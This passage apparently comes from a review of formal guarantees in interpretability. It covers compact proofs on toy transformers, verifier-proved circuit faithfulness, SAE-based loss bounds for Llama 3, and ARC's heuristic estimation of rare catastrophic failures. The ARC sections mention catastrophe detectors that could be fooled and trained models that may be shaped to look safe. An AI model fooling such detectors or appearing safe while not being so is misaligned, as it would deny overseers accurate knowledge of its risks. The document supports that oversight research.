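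For example, let y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to the margin and another contributes z − 10y. The sum is z, so it is never below 0. Bounding the parts separately gives 0 for the first (at y = 0) and −10 for the second (at y = 1), which add up to −10. We can improve this bound by using the fact that the second part depends mainly on y. Its average over z is 0.5 − 10y, and moving this average into the first part leaves 0.5 in the first and z − 0.5 in the second. The separate worst cases are now 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0, the true minimum. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick".

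The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Triples | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the simplification error | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

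The last figure is about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Random guessing would get 1.6% of all the sequences right, so this bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to add new information.

### Bound tightness as a grade for explanations

Where the explanation does not cover part of the network, the proof has to assume the values that would hurt accuracy most, so the proved accuracy measures how good the explanation is. One simplification assumes that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Gross and colleagues measured how dominant this pattern is in each network and found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds where it was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds between networks.

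This kind of grade is stricter than "loss recovered", the usual score for SAEs, because it accounts for the worst effect that everything left unexplained could have. But a low grade can also result from crude mathematics. For example, the mean+diff trick raised the proved accuracy from 35% to 70% without changing the network or the basic explanation.

The trick relies on a known pattern, but the hardest errors to bound have no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is very close to its simplified version, but computing the full product takes a lot of compute. Simplifying each matrix first takes less, but the proof must then cover the worst possible way the small errors could combine. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

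The problem could be much worse in a deep network. Suppose each of ten layers can double an error in its most sensitive direction but leaves a typical error about the same size. An initial error of 0.01 then usually stays near 0.01, but a proof has to allow for 10.24. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

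### Follow-up work on larger models

Compact proofs have helped with a dispute over a second toy task, which involves operations in mathematical groups. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that two teams had published explanations of the same network that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Later work found a more detailed explanation that gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods and judged compact proofs promising because they reward several qualities of a good explanation at once.

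Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could generate one automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single shared list of features. The proof moves through the model one layer at a time. If the reconstruction error before a layer is at most e, the error after it is at most

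Ke + t,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify an error and t is the new error made when features at one layer predict those at the next. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 within four layers.

Part of t arises because features interact. If one feature adds 3 to the input of a ReLU unit and another subtracts 2, the unit outputs 1. An explanation that considers only the stronger feature predicts 3. The error of 2 is no larger than the weaker feature's contribution, so a proof can bound it with little computation, but errors of this kind may still be large.

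In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a typical unit. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer retained 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but still vacuous for the whole model, so the approach has not yet been extended from the number-picking transformers to even a very small language model.

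### Circuits proved faithful across a region

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers think produces a given behaviour. They usually test it by switching off the rest of the network and running it on some examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region, such as all small pixel changes to a few images.

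A standard verifier analyses one network, so the method joins the network and the circuit into a larger one. Both halves receive the same input, and in the circuit's half, the parts of the network outside the circuit are fixed, usually at zero. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two halves' outputs.

It is much easier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's when the verifier analyses both together on a shared input. Suppose the network computes relu(x) + relu(4x − 2), the circuit keeps only relu(x), and the tolerance is 0.1. For x between 0.3 and 0.5, each output ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, so a verifier that bounded them separately would have to allow for a difference of 0.2. If it analyses them together, relu(x) cancels and leaves relu(4x − 2), which is 0 throughout this range. If x may reach 0.6, the proof correctly fails, because the difference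 there is 0.4. A test at x = 0.4 alone would have missed this, since the outputs are equal there.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time, from the last layers to the first. They keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is still faithful. For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on the original images instead of a proof. "Sampled" in the table refers to this version, and the fourth column shows how often its circuits were faithful throughout the region.

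| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold | Parts in proved circuit | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

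All the proved circuits hold because the search accepts only circuits that do. Surprisingly, they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so a few missing parts often explain why a sampled circuit fails. For CIFAR-10, the search took about 50 minutes per circuit, 13,000 times as long as sampling. The networks are also tiny, and the TaxiNet circuit keeps 85% of its network, so it simplifies the network very little.

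### What a faithful circuit leaves open

Each circuit applies to a batch of three images and small pixel changes to them. For CIFAR-10, Hadad and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 100 batches. None of these proofs shows that a single circuit explains how the network recognises a class such as cats.

The classification experiments also compare only the score of the correct class. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 4, while the circuit gives "cat" 5 and "dog" 6. The circuit passes with zero error, even though the network predicts "cat" and the circuit predicts "dog". Certifying every class score would catch this mismatch but make the proofs harder.

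Setting the missing parts to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the missing parts could take any values they reach on inputs in the region. Of the CIFAR-10 circuits found by setting missing parts to zero, 46.4% passed this test, compared with 33.3% of those found by setting them to average values. Circuits that were proved to pass it kept almost 66 of the 72 parts, so this network could be simplified only slightly under the stricter requirement.

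An example from the paper shows that several different circuits can be faithful to the same network. The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and always outputs x2. It combines several parts using "exclusive or", which returns 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. One part computes x2 directly. Two others compute x1 and "x1 exclusive-or x2", which combine to give x2. The single part and the pair are each perfectly faithful circuits. Someone who found only the pair could conclude that the output depends on x1 at an intermediate step, while someone who found only the single part would conclude that it doesn't.

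Finding the smallest circuit would settle this case, but a search that removes one part at a time can miss it. If a circuit consists of the direct part and two copies of x1 that cancel, removing any one part changes the output, but removing both copies does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the two regions, their search avoids this problem if it checks altered inputs and altered missing parts together. The circuit it finds then contains no smaller faithful circuit, though another circuit elsewhere in the network may still have fewer parts.

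Proving a circuit in this way makes it a more trustworthy explanation, but does not reduce the computation needed for verification, because the joined network contains the whole original. If this proof is feasible, verifying a safety property of the original directly probably is too. Compact proofs, by contrast, use the explanation to save computation.

### Bounding a language model's loss through its features

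Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, study much larger models by relying on random samples. They replace the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and call the altered model a proxy. They ask whether measurements of the proxy can guarantee that the original model predicts text well.

They measure loss in bits per token. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that guesses uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens has a loss of 16.97 bits. To keep the loss from becoming infinite, they mix every prediction equally with uniform guessing. Losses then lie between about 1 and 18 bits, so any two differ by at most about 17 bits.

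The proxy may use only features from a fixed list, which contains every feature that was active on a separate collection of text. The bound is

true loss ≤ proxy loss + reconstruction gap + 17η,

where each loss is an average over all text from the same source. The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions. The last term covers the share η of inputs that need a feature missing from the list. On these inputs, the restricted and unrestricted versions may differ by up to 17 bits. On all other inputs they are identical.

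For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the proxy loss is 6.21 bits, the gap is 0.92 and η is 0.29%, so the last term is 0.05. The sum is about 7.2 bits. The three quantities are estimates from 10,000 test sequences, and allowing for sampling error raises the bound to 7.92 bits at 95% confidence. This is far below the 16.97 bits for guessing.

The next table shows how this varies by layer. The fourth column is the lowest bound that the same measurements could give with unlimited test data. The last column shows how often the original model and the model with reconstructed activations agree on the most likely next token.

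| Layer | Proxy loss | Gap | Lowest possible bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, the bound never beats guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that it is better at later layers because the SAEs there reconstruct the activations more accurately and the remaining layers magnify the errors less. This pattern may be specific to this model and its SAEs, since the bound hardly varied with depth in GPT-2 Small.

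The bound effectively includes the loss added by reconstruction twice. Reconstruction raises the loss from 5.29 bits for the original model to 6.21 for the proxy, and the formula then adds the 0.92-bit difference again. The bound is therefore always looser than testing the original model directly, which gives 5.50 bits from the same 10,000 sequences. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and use the bound only to judge the SAE.

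Beating uniform guessing is a low standard for that purpose. Layer 20 meets it with enough data, even though its reconstructions change the model's top choice nearly two-thirds of the time. Layer 30's reconstructions still change it a third of the time, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, falls from 63.4% to 58.2%.

### What the loss bound misses

The bound limits only the average loss, so, like "loss recovered", it can hide rare failures. It also applies only to text like the test data, 32-token passages of English from the web. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones and measured again, the bound was still better than guessing, but it was not for sequences of entirely random tokens.

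The calculation doesn't use the features' labels, so the bound cannot show whether those labels are right. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that the gap grew sharply when they assigned each feature's strength to a different, randomly chosen feature. This confirms that the learned directions matter, but they point out that a dictionary of meaningless directions could behave the same way.

The term for missing features can also be far too pessimistic. Dropping every feature that had appeared fewer than 20 times raised the share of inputs needing a missing feature from 0.3% to 41%, and the bound rose from 7.9 to 14.8 bits. The formula assigns the maximum of 17 bits to each of these inputs, but the proxy's measured loss barely changed, from 6.2064 to 6.2065. Without the list, the bound would need only the proxy loss and the reconstruction gap.

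Finally, the results may understate how good the SAEs are. To compare models, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features for each activation, but the SAEs for Llama 3 were trained to keep 192, and those for GPT-2 and Gemma were trained with a penalty instead of a fixed number. At layer 30, a stricter version of the bound needed about 774,000 test sequences to beat guessing with 16 features, but only about 1,000 with 128. The near-zero agreement at layers 4 and 8 may partly reflect the limit of 64 features.

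### Heuristic estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of errors that build up only in the worst case, instead of bounding that effect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has pursued this idea since 2022. Its estimates rest on heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

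The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential benefit with a model that fails catastrophically only if three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, hold at once. If the conditions are independent, the probability of failure is 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, whereas observing the failure directly would take around 10^18. But if one rare event causes all three conditions, the true probability of failure is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a common cause, while a heuristic argument would have to include it if it existed.

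ARC's central conjecture is that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The algorithm must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The explanation need not make sense to people and may be as large as the network itself. ARC drops the requirement that latent variables have human meanings, except when defining a catastrophe. For that it envisages a separate detector, which could be fooled like the concept detectors described earlier.

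The main result so far appeared in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple feed-forward network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

1. Start with the averages of the inputs and the covariances, which measure how pairs of inputs vary together.
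2. At each multiplication by weights, compute the new averages and covariances from the old ones.
3. At each ReLU unit, use a formula for its effect on a nearly normal distribution. For a standard normal input, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.
4. Continue to the output. More accurate versions also track higher-order quantities, called cumulants, that describe how far the distribution is from normal.

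For a network of width n, the best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small target error and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the software.

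The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% even for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computation. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100 million has a 99% chance of never appearing in a million samples.

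All this works only for networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the low-order quantities miss, so the algorithm would need advice about what else to track. ARC's earlier research included trained transformers, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling on them. The team then moved to simpler models to develop the theory.

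The main dispute is over how to obtain the advice. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi argued that an explanation must divide its limited capacity among a network's many parts, and that nobody knows how to do this. According to a 2026 reply, a more concrete plan has made this step unnecessary. Under the new plan, a random network needs no advice, and advice only has to describe the structure that training adds.

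The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes how this might work. ARC would monitor the model throughout training and record new structure as it forms, because a finished network could in principle have workings that no practical analysis would uncover. It would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Information about the inputs would still have to come from observation, since no analysis of a model's weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help. ARC considers this acceptable because nothing has shaped the world's data to look safe, as training may have done to the model. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of input that ARC had modelled.

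Paul Christiano, whose 2019 post inspired latent adversarial training, has returned to lead ARC and calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. According to the June post, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with structure, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
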